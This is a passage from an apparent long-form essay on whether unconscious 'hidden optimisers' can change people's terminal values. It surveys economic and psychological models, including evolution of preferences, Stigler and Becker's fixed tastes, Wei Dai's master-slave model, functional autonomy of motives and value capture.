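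Under the theorem, the disposition that helps a player is altruism in some games and spite in others, so it need not be admirable. It also need not benefit everyone. In the producers' example, selection eventually gives both producers a love of producing worth about 15.8 per unit, and each then makes a profit of 13,961, which is less than they would make if neither had it.

The proof also requires that players can vary their actions smoothly, and that the outcome is neither at the edge of what they can do nor one of a continuous range of possible outcomes. The trust game fails the first condition because the trustee can only honour or betray, so a slight dislike of betraying has no effect. The main result assumes that players know one another's preferences or have at least learned to respond as if they did.

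Heifetz and colleagues relax this last assumption in the producers' example. The love of producing settles at about 7.9 if the producers can see each other's preferences in only half of their meetings, and disappears if they never can. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the question more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They found that when players can see one another's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it gives them the highest payoff they could get by acting alike. When preferences are invisible, an outcome is stable if nobody could gain materially by acting differently, so a population might be stuck with an outcome that is bad for everyone.

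They also found that even a very small chance of seeing another person's preferences can make some of these bad outcomes unstable. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on the signal being clear, because the outcomes remain stable if people often receive almost uninformative signals.

In the trust game, an occasional but unmistakable sign of honesty could start its spread, while a constant but faint one could not. Suppose that one trustee in a hundred is honest. If trusters occasionally recognise an honest trustee for certain, that trustee earns 2 on those occasions while everyone else earns nothing. But if the only sign of honesty is a facial expression that is twice as common among honest people, someone who shows it still has only about a 2% chance of being honest. The truster needs a chance of at least a third, so won't deal.

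One objection is that evolution would simply produce better fakers, and Psychohistorian raised much the same objection to Alexander's model. Heifetz and colleagues report Frank's answer about blushing. The body's signs of emotion are automatic reactions that help people respond quickly to danger. Someone who could control them consciously might lie more successfully but would react more slowly to predators.

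In a version of the producers' example that penalises pretending, both the real love of producing and the displayed love evolve. With one choice of penalty, the real love settles at 12.7 and the displayed love at 15.8, so people do love producing but exaggerate how much. As the penalty gets smaller, the real love shrinks towards zero, so the case for real values depends on how heavily faking them is penalised.

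The difficulty of faking can itself evolve. *Why Are We Conscious?* (Bidner and Francois, 2025) models selfish people who can pass as cooperators if they learn to describe a cooperator's inner life. The richer that inner life is, the harder it is to describe. Fakers therefore create pressure for cooperators to develop richer inner lives, as long as faking is neither too easy nor too hard. Bidner and Francois have the much more ambitious aim of explaining consciousness, but in their model the spread of faking can favour something harder to fake.

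Evolution can favour values other than self-interest even when other people can't see them. Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude in their review, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and people mix widely in a large population. If people with a rare new preference meet one another more often than by chance, perhaps because families stay in the same area, evolution favours some concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

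### Wanting the means for their own sake

The second reason for real values would apply even to someone who lived alone. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask, as Yudkowsky does, why evolution gave people any aim except having descendants. Someone who fully understood how the world works would have more descendants if descendants were all they wanted. But nobody understands it that well, and natural selection can't easily supply the knowledge. A mutation can make people like carrots a little more, but it is vastly harder for mutations to build in an understanding of what vitamin A does for health.

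In their model, a person decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. Success means living long enough to reproduce. Its probability is *p* if the person accepts and *q* if they refuse. The person receives a signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. If success is worth 1 to them and eating is worth *y* in itself, they accept when

y + (estimate of p − estimate of q) > 0

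When *y* is zero, food is only a means to success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that a *y* of zero is best only if, in the cases where the person estimates that accepting and refusing are equally good, the two really are equally good on average. Otherwise, a *y* that makes up for the error gives the person a better chance of success.

In one of their examples, the person can see *p* exactly, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the person's signal about it is pure noise. Someone who eats only as a means to success will succeed half the time. With *y* at its best value, 1/3, the success rate rises to about 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for a person with perfect information. The taste for food therefore recovers nearly half of the success lost to bad information, without improving the person's understanding of the world.

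Better beliefs would not usually make such tastes unnecessary. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a rule for interpreting signals might happen to work without these tastes for one value of *q*. But people face many kinds of situation and can't be born with a suitable rule for each.

The best values only have to correct what people get wrong, so they don't simply match how important things are for survival. Someone who likes sex and knows courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels explain the fear of snakes in the same way. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in a thousand and leaves the rest unharmed, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but most people who eat it will survive and learn their mistake. Someone who is wrong about the swamp may keep crossing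 it until they die. It is therefore useful to keep fearing snakes even after someone says the swamp is safe.

Wanting intermediate things may also make learning easier. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the economist Arthur Robson, who pointed out that someone who cared only about descendants would have very few results to learn from. Similarly, a mathematician who cared only about reputation might have to wait years to learn whether a line of work was worthwhile, while one who loves solving problems gets some indication every week.

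Samuelson and Swinkels study what natural selection can pass on to a person. Their argument would apply to a hidden optimiser inside the mind only if parts of one brain differed in information in a similar way. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo model such a difference in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008). One system in their model plans ahead but lacks information about how much the person would enjoy consuming something now. Another has this information but gives no weight to the future. The planning system does best by imposing a rule that allows more consumption only in return for more work. It is a hidden optimiser of a sort, but it restricts the other system's choices without changing its goals. Differences in information may therefore make it useful for one part of a brain to control another, without any need to change terminal values.

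### Whether a habit or a false belief would do as well

Both arguments show that a person can benefit from being disposed to act against their apparent interests, but not that this disposition has to be a terminal value. A trustee who wrongly believed that betrayers always suffer a punishment worth 2 would also value betrayal at 1 and honour the trust. A trustee who kept agreements out of habit, without considering alternatives, would honour it too. If the truster could see the belief or the habit, the trustee would earn 2 points in either case.

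The same is true of the producers. Heifetz and colleagues interpret the extra 15 as overconfidence, a false belief about how much each unit will bring in, but the figures in the table don't depend on that interpretation. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, someone who overestimated the chance of success from eating by 1/3 would make the same choices as someone who valued eating at 1/3. Samuelson and Swinkels rule out the overestimate by assuming that people interpret all signals by one rule, which leaves no room for a special error about food. That assumption is reasonable for knowledge about nutrition, but their argument depends heavily on it.

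There are still reasons to expect real values rather than false beliefs or habits that imitate them. Evidence can correct a false belief, so a trustee who is loyal only because they think betrayers get punished might start betraying people after learning that many don't. A terminal value would survive that discovery. People who still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless seem to have more than a mistaken belief about snakes. A habit of returning lost wallets gives no guidance about an overpayment from a bank, but someone who cares about honesty can apply it to situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met.

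A complicated enough set of rules could cover those situations too, and might do better than a value. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes newcomers who copy the behaviour of the existing population but cooperate when they meet one another. Such strategies undermine the claim that concern for others is stable in the earlier models. But they may take more effort to learn and carry out, and that effort could give the advantage back to people who simply act on what they want. If so, values last because they are an easy way to produce roughly the right behaviour.

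Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argue in *Emotions as strategic signals* that emotions are social signals that get their meaning from shared conventions, and that Frank was wrong to treat them as states inside people. They think emotions can secure commitment in assurance games, where each person wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating whatever the other does. A defender of Frank could reply that someone who dislikes cheating enough no longer prefers to cheat, and so is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. But this reply assumes that the person already has that dislike, which the signal alone can't show.

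Collins adds that people adapt their behaviour to the rewards on offer and their chance of being caught, and thinks Frank gives this too little weight. Honesty that varied with the chance of being caught would be at least partly instrumental. It could also be a real but limited value that large enough rewards outweigh. In the trust game, for example, the dislike of betrayal worth 2 points would not prevent a betrayal that gained 5 points.

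### From generations to a single life

Neither argument was designed to explain a change like the number theorist's. In the evolutionary models, a population changes because people with some preferences leave more successors than people with others. Heifetz and colleagues allow for education and imitation as well as genetic inheritance, so the process could be much faster than biological evolution. Even so, a population in their model could go from mostly selfish to mostly honest while each person kept the same values for life.

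Frank's argument also seems to count against the revision of values within a person's lifetime. If an unconscious process could remove the trustee's dislike of betrayal as soon as the truster had dealt, the trustee would get 3 instead of 2, but a truster who expected this would refuse to deal. Wei Dai's candidate who loses their altruism on reaching office faces the same problem. Voters who understood the process would have little reason to care that the altruism was sincere during the campaign.

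A trustee could still gain from values that sometimes change. Suppose the dislike disappears before the trustee's choice with probability *r*. The truster expects 2 − 3r and will deal as long as *r* is no more than 2/3, while the trustee's average payoff rises to 2 + r. But trusters who can choose between trustees will prefer those with more stable values, so a trustee whose values might change will lose business. Commitment therefore fits best with values that last as long as other people depend on them and change only between relationships or careers. The number theorist might fit this pattern, if nobody was still relying on them to do mathematics.

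Samuelson and Swinkels describe wants that change from one moment to the next. Cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. They suggest this is because people have had better information about how to get food than about whether to eat it. Someone who thinks a hunting trip is too dangerous is probably right, but someone who sees no need to eat the steak in front of them may be underestimating the risk of famine. So it is useful for people to feel worse about leaving a steak in front of them than about not going out to hunt one. In one of their examples, the best push towards accepting an option is 1/8 when the option is out of sight and 3/8 when it is present.

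Robson and Samuelson (2011) consider longer periods in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*. They argue that there can be an evolutionary advantage in adjusting what people enjoy to their circumstances, and they use this to explain why people routinely expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get. In both cases, a person's wants change within a lifetime according to an inherited pattern, so no process has to calculate that a new want would serve the person's interests better.

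A change from mathematics to politics is harder to explain in this way. Natural selection can give people a taste for food because food has mattered for millions of years, but modern careers are too recent for it to have shaped tastes for the ones that bring status. Samuelson and Swinkels expect inherited tastes to matter most where people's own information is poor, and beliefs to matter more where conditions change quickly and people can observe the changes. Careers are much more like hunting than eating in this respect. By their reasoning, we would expect people to have a lasting desire for something like admiration and to find out for themselves whether mathematics or politics is the better way to get it.

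## The view that ultimate ends stay fixed and only means change

A person with a lasting desire for admiration might turn from mathematics to politics to satisfy it, and a more general theory explains other changes in behaviour the same way. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposed that tastes hardly change over time and hardly differ between people. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes". George Stigler and Gary Becker thought people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most economists took the saying to mean that discussion has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker said that when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including the value of people's time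 and the skills they have.

On this view, nothing changes people's terminal values, so a hidden optimiser can't either. It can only change what people believe, what they can do and what they must give up to get what they want.

### What people buy and what they want

Stigler and Becker use "commodities" to mean the things people ultimately want, as distinct from the things they buy. A household produces commodities from purchases, time and skill. For example, a concert ticket is a purchase that helps produce the appreciation of music, which is a commodity. Commodities have no market price, but people choose more of them when producing them takes less money or time.

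Music was a hard case for them. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker start from two formulas:

M = M(t, S)

S now = h(past M, E)

The amount of appreciation, M, depends on the time spent listening, t, and on a stock of musical skill, S. Skill makes each hour of listening more productive. It grows with past appreciation and with education, E. The cost of one more unit of appreciation is then

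π = w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the person's time, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour would produce, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building up skill. As skill grows, MP rises and appreciation gets cheaper. A shrinks as people age, because they have fewer years left in which to use the skill, but Stigler and Becker expect the gain in skill to outweigh this at least while people are young. The listener consumes more music because it costs them less, and their taste for it never changes.

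Suppose someone has 10 free hours a week to divide between music and walking. For simplicity, they ignore how this week's listening affects later skill. An hour of music produces S units of appreciation, an hour of walking produces one unit of pleasure, and utility is √(appreciation) + √(pleasure from walking). Utility is highest with 10S/(1 + S) hours of music. A novice with S = 1/4 therefore listens for 2 hours, and an expert with S = 4 listens for 8.

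Stigler and Becker treat heroin in the same way, except that the stock shrinks. The commodity is euphoria, and each use of heroin reduces the capacity to feel it later, so euphoria gets more expensive and people get less of it. They may still use more heroin if they are very unwilling to give up euphoria as its price rises. The heroin rows below show a user with $10 a day and a utility of −1/(euphoria) − 1/(dollars left for other things).

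| | Enjoyment from each hour or dollar | Hours or dollars spent, out of 10 | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, novice | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Music, some skill | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Music, expert | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Heroin, early use | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Heroin, regular use | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Heroin, heavy use | 1/16 | 8 | 0.5 |

Both people's utility functions stay the same in every row, even though each person ends up spending four times as much as at first and an acquaintance might say they had developed a taste. Strohmaier and Messerli expected heroin to alter a person's fundamental preferences, whereas in Stigler and Becker's account the user wants exactly what they always wanted and is getting worse at producing it. Stigler and Becker also reverse the common claim that addiction makes users insensitive to the price of heroin. In their account, use grows because users were already insensitive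 to the cost of euphoria.

### Advertising and the desire for distinction

Advertising is the closest thing in the theory to a hidden optimiser outside the person. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that its central function is to create new desires. Stigler and Becker argue that it only changes how much of a commodity people think they will get from a product. If advertising leads a household to expect g units of the commodity from each unit of a product priced at p, each unit of the commodity costs p/g.

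For example, suppose a buyer wants a $100 bracelet for the prestige it brings. At first they expect 2 units of prestige from it, at $50 each. After a successful campaign they expect 5, at $20 each, and they buy it. Their desire for prestige stays the same throughout. The campaign works equally well if its message is false, since Stigler and Becker allow the buyer's knowledge to be "real or fancied". A misled buyer is like the deceived donor, who went back to the clinic after learning the true figures. If Galbraith is right, some buyers should still want the bracelet after they learn that it impresses nobody.

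Stigler and Becker list large cars, expensive furs, elaborate parties and a respected occupation as sources of prestige that compete with jewellery. Mathematics and politics could both go on that list, and the number theorist would then have switched from one source of prestige to another.

Their account of fashion suggests why such a switch might happen. A person's social distinction is the sum of what their surroundings give them and what their own efforts add. Distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it, everyone else's surroundings get worse and they have to do more to keep up. A mathematician whose rivals started winning prizes could lose distinction without doing any worse work, and might look for it elsewhere. Stigler and Becker also expect a lasting change in conditions to affect young people's behaviour more than older people's, because older people have put years into skills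 that suit the old conditions and have less time to benefit from learning new ones.

The advertising model doesn't fully fit the number theorist. The bracelet's buyer believes that it will bring prestige, but the number theorist has no such belief about politics and would sincerely deny having gone into it for admiration. If a fixed desire for distinction explains the change, some part of the mind that the number theorist can't observe must have noticed that politics would satisfy that desire better.

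### Counting the divided mind as one person

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai considers the possibility that a person's ultimate ends stay fixed and only the means change. Every mind contains many subordinate processes, each with its own task. Each process, viewed alone, would seem to have its task as a terminal value, but nobody would count that task among the person's true preferences. Wei Dai asks why the conscious part should be different. If it isn't, the person's terminal values are those of the unconscious part, which never change.

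This reading fits the person's choices well. In the model's earlier numerical example, mathematics served the unconscious part better at 25 and politics did at 50. An undivided person with the same aims would also have gone from mathematics into politics, without needing any change in values.

The difference appears when new information reaches the conscious part first. An undivided status-seeker would give up mathematics on learning that it would never bring admiration, whereas the conscious part in Wei Dai's model would carry on for a while. A defender of the whole-person reading can reply that the news hasn't yet reached the part that plans. Even if so, the love of mathematics is still a terminal value by the earlier definition until it disappears. To deny that a terminal value has changed, the whole-person reading must attribute to the person a goal that they neither know about nor would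 recognise.

Wei Dai also has doubts about this reading. The conscious part may be the only part with any moral significance, and it is in charge from day to day. But its values depend on when you ask, and it seems wrong to Wei Dai to let chance decide what someone truly wants. One reader disagreed, pointing out that people often come to love someone through a series of accidents and don't love them any less for it.

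### Whether people mean it when they say they want to change

A more direct way to defend fixed ends is to doubt what people say about their own ends. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that much, perhaps most, talk of weak will is social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. His example is a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Suppose he prefers alcohol to his family. People will be horrified if he admits it but will give him some pity if he says he was a fool, and he can go on drinking either way.

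Customers of the company stickK sign a contract to forfeit money if they fail to lose weight or meet some other goal. Shortly before some Yale academics launched the company, Caplan argued that such contracts should be popular if people really wanted to change, but predicted that they would remain a niche product. When he returned to the subject on Econlib (2014), customers had about $17 million at stake and the company claimed credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. Caplan called this impressive for a start-up but an abject failure by national standards, and concluded that there isn't much demand for self-control.

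The prediction came true, but it doesn't distinguish Caplan's explanation from others. One reader, Michael Sullivan, pointed out that the contract offers only a penalty. Suppose staking $500 on the contract would raise a dieter's chance of success from 40% to 60%. The dieter would still have a 40% chance of losing the $500, an expected cost of $200, so the contract is worth signing only if success is worth more than $1,000 to the dieter. Someone who valued it at $900 would be right to refuse, even though they wanted to lose weight.

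People may also get their self-control elsewhere. Another reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large company whose members have to weigh themselves in front of one another. The economist David Laibson argues in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) that schools and employers use many methods to force people to work, and that people join them voluntarily, but that they don't advertise the forcing. If he is right, much of the demand for self-control wouldn't show up in a count of stickK's customers.

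Scott Alexander answered Caplan in 2009 in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. In the everyday account of weak will, the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes over his actions. In what Alexander calls the Cynic's Theory, the drinker really wants to drink, but his conscious mind takes over his thoughts and makes him believe otherwise. In both accounts, the conscious mind decides what he says and the unconscious mind decides what he does. Alexander concluded that they describe the same facts and differ only in which preference counts as real. He added that the failure of stickK does not help to choose between them, because whatever stops the drinker from giving up alcohol could also stop him from signing a stickK contract.

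This equivalence holds only if the drinker believes what he says. If he knows that he prefers whisky, we would expect him to stop pretending when he is alone. Alexander says that he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and that dieters usually don't bring out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and feel guilty if they do. He admits that he could be lying about himself, but secret attempts to change are common enough that conscious lying can't be the whole explanation. Caplan's claim can still hold if the drinker has deceived himself, and in that case Alexander is right that the facts are the same either way.

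Whether hidden optimisers change terminal values then depends on which preferences we call real. If the drinker's real preferences are the ones that guide his actions, a change in what he sincerely says he wants is only a change in speech. Alexander prefers to side with the conscious mind because it can reason, has moral views and has experiences. These are good reasons to care more about what it wants, but they don't show that its wants have much influence on what the person does.

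Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, argued that most mental illnesses are extreme preferences and proposed a test for telling a preference from an inability. He repeats the test in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*. If pointing a gun at alcoholics makes them stop drinking, they could have stopped all along and preferred not to. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander imagines a mother who misses her child's wedding because of a migraine. Her desire to attend has a strength of 100, and her desire to stay in a dark room has a strength of 200. A threat to shoot her unless she went would add 9,999 to her desire to attend, so she would go. The test shows that she was able to go, but it would be absurd to conclude that she hadn't really wanted to.

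Some failures of will may have no hidden aim behind them. One reader of Alexander's 2009 post said they wanted to have done their homework but didn't want to be doing it, and compared this to a hungry rat separated from its food by an electrified floor. A clever rat crosses immediately, since it will have to cross eventually. A duller one waits until its hunger hurts as much as the shock would. A very stupid rat notices that stepping on the floor adds the pain of the shock to the pain of hunger, so it never crosses and starves. All of these rats want to eat and avoid pain, and they behave differently only because they add up the pain differently, as someone who believes in fixed ends would expect.

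### When a goal turns into appearing to pursue it

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, thinks that something more purposeful often happens. In his 2011 post *The curse of identity*, he describes helping to found the Finnish Pirate Party and becoming its spokesman because the other members liked his writing. He was badly suited to the job because he hated talking to strangers on the phone and needed time to think, while reporters wanted quick statements, sometimes seconds after their call had woken him. He eventually passed most of the work to other people, but by then he had noticeably damaged the party's cause.

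Sotala believed he was working to advance the party. He now thinks that as soon as he set this goal, his brain replaced it with the goal of doing something that looked like prestigious work for the party. Being the spokesman served this new goal very well but was a poor way to advance the party. He sees the same pattern in charities that struggle to find people for dull but necessary jobs, and in people who want to be writers but don't want to write.

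The substitution could have happened in two ways. Sotala may have stopped caring about the party's success and started caring about looking devoted to it, which would be a change in his terminal values. Or he may have still cared about the party, but a desire for prestige that he had always had began to drive his actions. His regret is some evidence that he still cared, because he regrets the harm to the cause. But he would also have had reason to regret his poor interviews if he had only wanted to look good.

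Sotala's response after he noticed the pattern is better evidence. He wrote that just realizing the problem had helped somewhat. He had been struggling to take a lot of mathematics because he had come to see it as the most prestigious subject. When he understood this, he felt a burden lift and saw that he could take easier courses and finish his master's degree. If he had come to want prestige for its own sake, learning this would have given him no reason to choose less prestigious courses. The altered donor, who had come to value status, gave to the gala despite already knowing the true figures. Sotala changed his plans, so his original goal had probably survived and had only stopped guiding his actions.

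However, the recovery was only partial. Sotala admitted that he kept refreshing the page to see whether his post had gained more votes, and that some of his new plans would bring him status in a different community. He also warned that people can deliberately choose the least prestigious work to prove how little they care about prestige, in which case they are still working on their image. His desire for status may therefore just have become better hidden. His report is also one person's account of his own motives, which his theory gives us reason to distrust.

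One reader objected that damaging your own cause isn't prestigious, so a brain pursuing prestige had done it badly. Sotala answered that prestige here means whatever the person considers prestigious. This is reasonable, but it means almost any failure could count as a pursuit of prestige.

### Whether any observation could refute the view

The same difficulty affects every version of the claim that ultimate ends are fixed. Its defenders can explain any change of heart by adding another basic desire or another stock of skill. If the number theorist goes into politics, they can say the theorist wanted distinction, and if the theorist enters a monastery instead, they can say the aim was peace of mind or a reputation for holiness.

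Stigler and Becker heard this objection before they published. Freedman (2016), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*, quotes a letter that the editor of the *American Economic Review* sent them in April 1976. The editor liked the paper and thought the section on advertising was the most original, but did not think the sections on addiction, habits and fads produced any hypotheses that evidence could refute, even in principle.

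In the published version, Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly, and say that economists should judge it by how much it helps them explain. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which reviews how economists have dealt with changing preferences, quotes a distinction between claiming that preferences really are stable and claiming only that explanations based on stable preferences are better than others. Stigler and Becker's comparison with the Rocky Mountains suggests the first claim, and their talk of what "one may usefully treat" as stable suggests the second. Only the first would show that hidden optimisers can't change terminal values, because a useful assumption can be false, as when engineers treat the ground under a house as flat.

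Stigler and Becker do predict that a tax should reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good relatively little and the use of a beneficially addictive one relatively more. In the middle rows of the table above, doubling the price of heroin would reduce purchases by about 41%. If every hour of music required an hour of travel, listening would fall by 67%. They also expect fashions to be strongest in goods that other people can see and that soon wear out, so they expect more fashion in furniture than in houses and none in car pistons. They expect rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than poor ones, even if people's tastes are the same. Becker later extended the approach in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), where past experience and social influence each build up a stock that affects what people choose.

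These predictions could turn out to be wrong, so the theory has some content, but they don't depend on tastes being fixed. In the music example, utility from listening was √(S × t), which equals √S × √t. We can therefore describe the same person either as producing more appreciation from each hour or as having a taste for hours of music that has grown from 1/2 to 1 to 2. Both descriptions imply the same choices and the same response to a tax. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that they have partly translated unstable tastes into changes in how households produce commodities. They think this is an advantage because it keeps economists looking for causes.

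Direct tests of stable preferences run into the same problem. *It's complicated* (2026) uses household surveys to test whether single people and people in couples could have the same stable preferences over what they buy. In one panel of 605 couples and 463 single people, they clearly could not. In a Russian panel, the evidence from some groups of years is too weak to reject stable preferences, partly because prices varied too little. But these are preferences for things people buy, so Stigler and Becker could reply that couples and single people have the same basic desires but produce meals and company differently.

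Evidence about how preferences change may not settle the matter either. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) proves that when people's past choices alter their later preferences, their behaviour can show patterns that could not arise if preferences changed only for outside reasons. But past choices also affect the later choices of a listener whose tastes are fixed and whose skill is growing, so finding that past choices matter would not show that tastes had changed.

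A more informative test would be whether the supposed stock of skill behaves like a skill. If musical taste is mostly skill, people who can hear more in a piece should usually want to hear it more, and those who lose interest should have lost some of their ability. It would then be hard to explain a retired critic who could still pick out every wrong note but no longer cared for music and hadn't found an easier way to get the same enjoyment. Stigler and Becker could suppose that the critic had lost a capacity to enjoy music that is separate from the ability to understand it, but such a capacity is very close to what most people mean by a taste.

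### Choosing the values to judge by

Economists can also model changes in values directly. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) suppose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. A person can hold a mixture of worldviews and choose a different one for the future. They choose by considering both how they would judge their future life from the new worldview and how they judge it from the present one. The weight on the present worldview is λ, and people with a lower λ have more of what Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

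An example from *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (Liu, 2026) shows how this works. The numbers are Liu's, with careers added to make them easier to follow.

| | Teaching | Mathematical research | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical worldview | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Political worldview | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Someone with the equal mixture chooses to teach. If they adopted the mathematical worldview, they would do research and value it at 1, but at present they value a life of research at −1. Their overall assessment of converting is

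(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

Staying as they are is worth 0, so they convert if λ is below 1/2 and never convert if it is above 1/2, although nothing prevents them. Liu uses this example to disprove Bernheim and colleagues' conjecture that people with low flexibility would end up with a single pure worldview.

A committed mathematician in the example would never convert to politics, because they already get the highest value available. But suppose politics became more rewarding, so that someone with the political worldview would value it at 6. The mathematician would assess conversion at 6(1 − λ) − 3λ, or 6 − 9λ, and would convert if λ were below 5/9. This would change their terminal values, because afterwards they would value research at −3 and would not want it even if it were as prestigious as ever.

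The person in this model chooses knowingly, so there is no hidden optimiser, but the model shows how one could work. A recruiter might persuade a flexible person to adopt a movement's values by exaggerating how fulfilling life in it would be. The recruiter would have changed only a belief, and the person would have changed their own terminal values because of it. Discovering the exaggeration later might not undo the change, since the person would by then judge the movement by its own values.

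A defender of fixed ends could say that people in this model have one unchanging goal, to be satisfied with their lives, and that worldviews are means to it. The model does need a common scale for comparing satisfaction across worldviews, since, as Liu points out, adding a constant to the numbers for one worldview can change which one a person chooses. The defender's description is accurate for someone with a λ of 0, who picks whichever worldview will leave them most satisfied. But someone with a λ of 0.7 keeps teaching, at a value of 0, when they could become a contented mathematician, at a value of 1. A fixed desire for satisfaction can't explain this choice, which they make because of what they care about now.

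## The view that terminal and instrumental values cannot be kept apart

Wei Dai's model and Stigler and Becker's theory differ on whether terminal values change, but both assume that terminal values are distinct from the means of satisfying them. Other writers describe cases where the two are hard to distinguish. If wanting something as a means can gradually turn into wanting it for its own sake, or if no evidence could show which of the two it is, there may be no definite answer as to which kind of goal a hidden optimiser has changed.

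### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill discussed such changes in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he defends the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He accepted the obvious objection that people also desire money and virtue. People at first value money only for what it will buy, but many come to want to have it more than they want to spend it, and this desire may grow even as they lose interest in the things money buys. Mill thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue.

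Mill claimed that happiness is the only thing people want as an end. He accepted that some people want money or virtue for its own sake, but said that such things become parts of their happiness rather than means to it. What makes up a person's happiness can therefore change while happiness remains the ultimate end. A manipulator who turned a saint into a miser would have changed what that person wanted for its own sake, even though the person pursued happiness both before and after. So Mill's claim doesn't support the view that terminal values stay fixed.

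In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) turned the observation into a general principle. He complained that psychologists traced every adult motive to a few instincts or needs that everyone shares. In his view, a motive can grow out of such a need and then become independent of it. For example, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker.

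One of Allport's examples is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes he will support her in her old age. As she looks after him, she comes to love him. She sticks by him even if he grows up to be a criminal who drains her money and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him.

Her care at first depends on other ends and later outlasts them, so this story, unlike most, describes the want both before and after the change. But Allport presents her as a familiar type rather than a case he studied. His experimental evidence mostly shows that behaviour persists. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. One experimenter twice put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears, and a month after the start the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although a microscope showed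 no irritation. Factory workers who sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

None of these findings shows that a new terminal value has formed. A rat may keep cleaning its ears out of habit without wanting to, and Mill himself pointed out that habit can keep people doing things they no longer desire. The mother seems to have more than a habit, since she would also act out of love in new situations, such as her son's arrest.

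The psychologist William McDougall objected to an earlier version of the principle. If practising a means turns it into a motive, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, but people don't walk or get dressed because they are good at it. Allport answered that only unfinished skills drive people. A child who is learning to dress does it for its own sake and loses interest once it becomes automatic. Nobody finishes with art, science or love, so these can hold a person's interest for life. This answer suits mathematics well but is less convincing for the rats and the phobias that Allport also cites, because those cases involve nothing to perfect.

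### Changing ends by waiting

If means sometimes become ends, a hidden optimiser that can directly set only instrumental goals can still change terminal values. It can give a person a reason to do something and keep that reason in place until they do it for its own sake.

Suppose a recruiter wants someone to spend their evenings at a movement's meetings. The person values a free evening at 3 and at first gets nothing from the meetings themselves, so the recruiter has to offer meals and company worth at least 3. Each month of attendance adds 0.5 to the value the person places on the meetings for their own sake. By the fifth month this value is 2, so the recruiter only has to offer meals and company worth 1, though the person would leave if the recruiter stopped offering them. By the eighth month it is 3.5, and the person will come without them. This can happen without the recruiter lying,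 since the meals and company were real, and without the person being sincere at first. Allport mentions a professional hostess who grows fond of a role that used to irritate her and is unhappy when she loses it.

This method is limited because many means never become ends, however long people use them. Someone may visit the dentist for forty years without coming to value the visits for their own sake. The recruiter would need to know which activities people come to love, and Allport's answer to McDougall is at best a rough guide to that.

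The new value's independence can also be a problem for the optimiser. Allport describes a good workman who can't bring himself to do a shoddy job even when his high standards cost him money. If an unconscious drive for status had led the number theorist to love mathematics in this way, it could not simply remove that love when mathematics stopped bringing status. Allport's principle therefore better explains how someone comes to love mathematics than how they suddenly stop. The value's independence is less of a problem for the recruiter, as long as the movement still needs people at its meetings.

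### When a measure replaces a value

A means can also replace the end it serves because it is easier to measure. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long holiday in Europe with a friend. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

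Value capture, as he defines it, starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually simplified, such as a score. They adopt it unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of their life.

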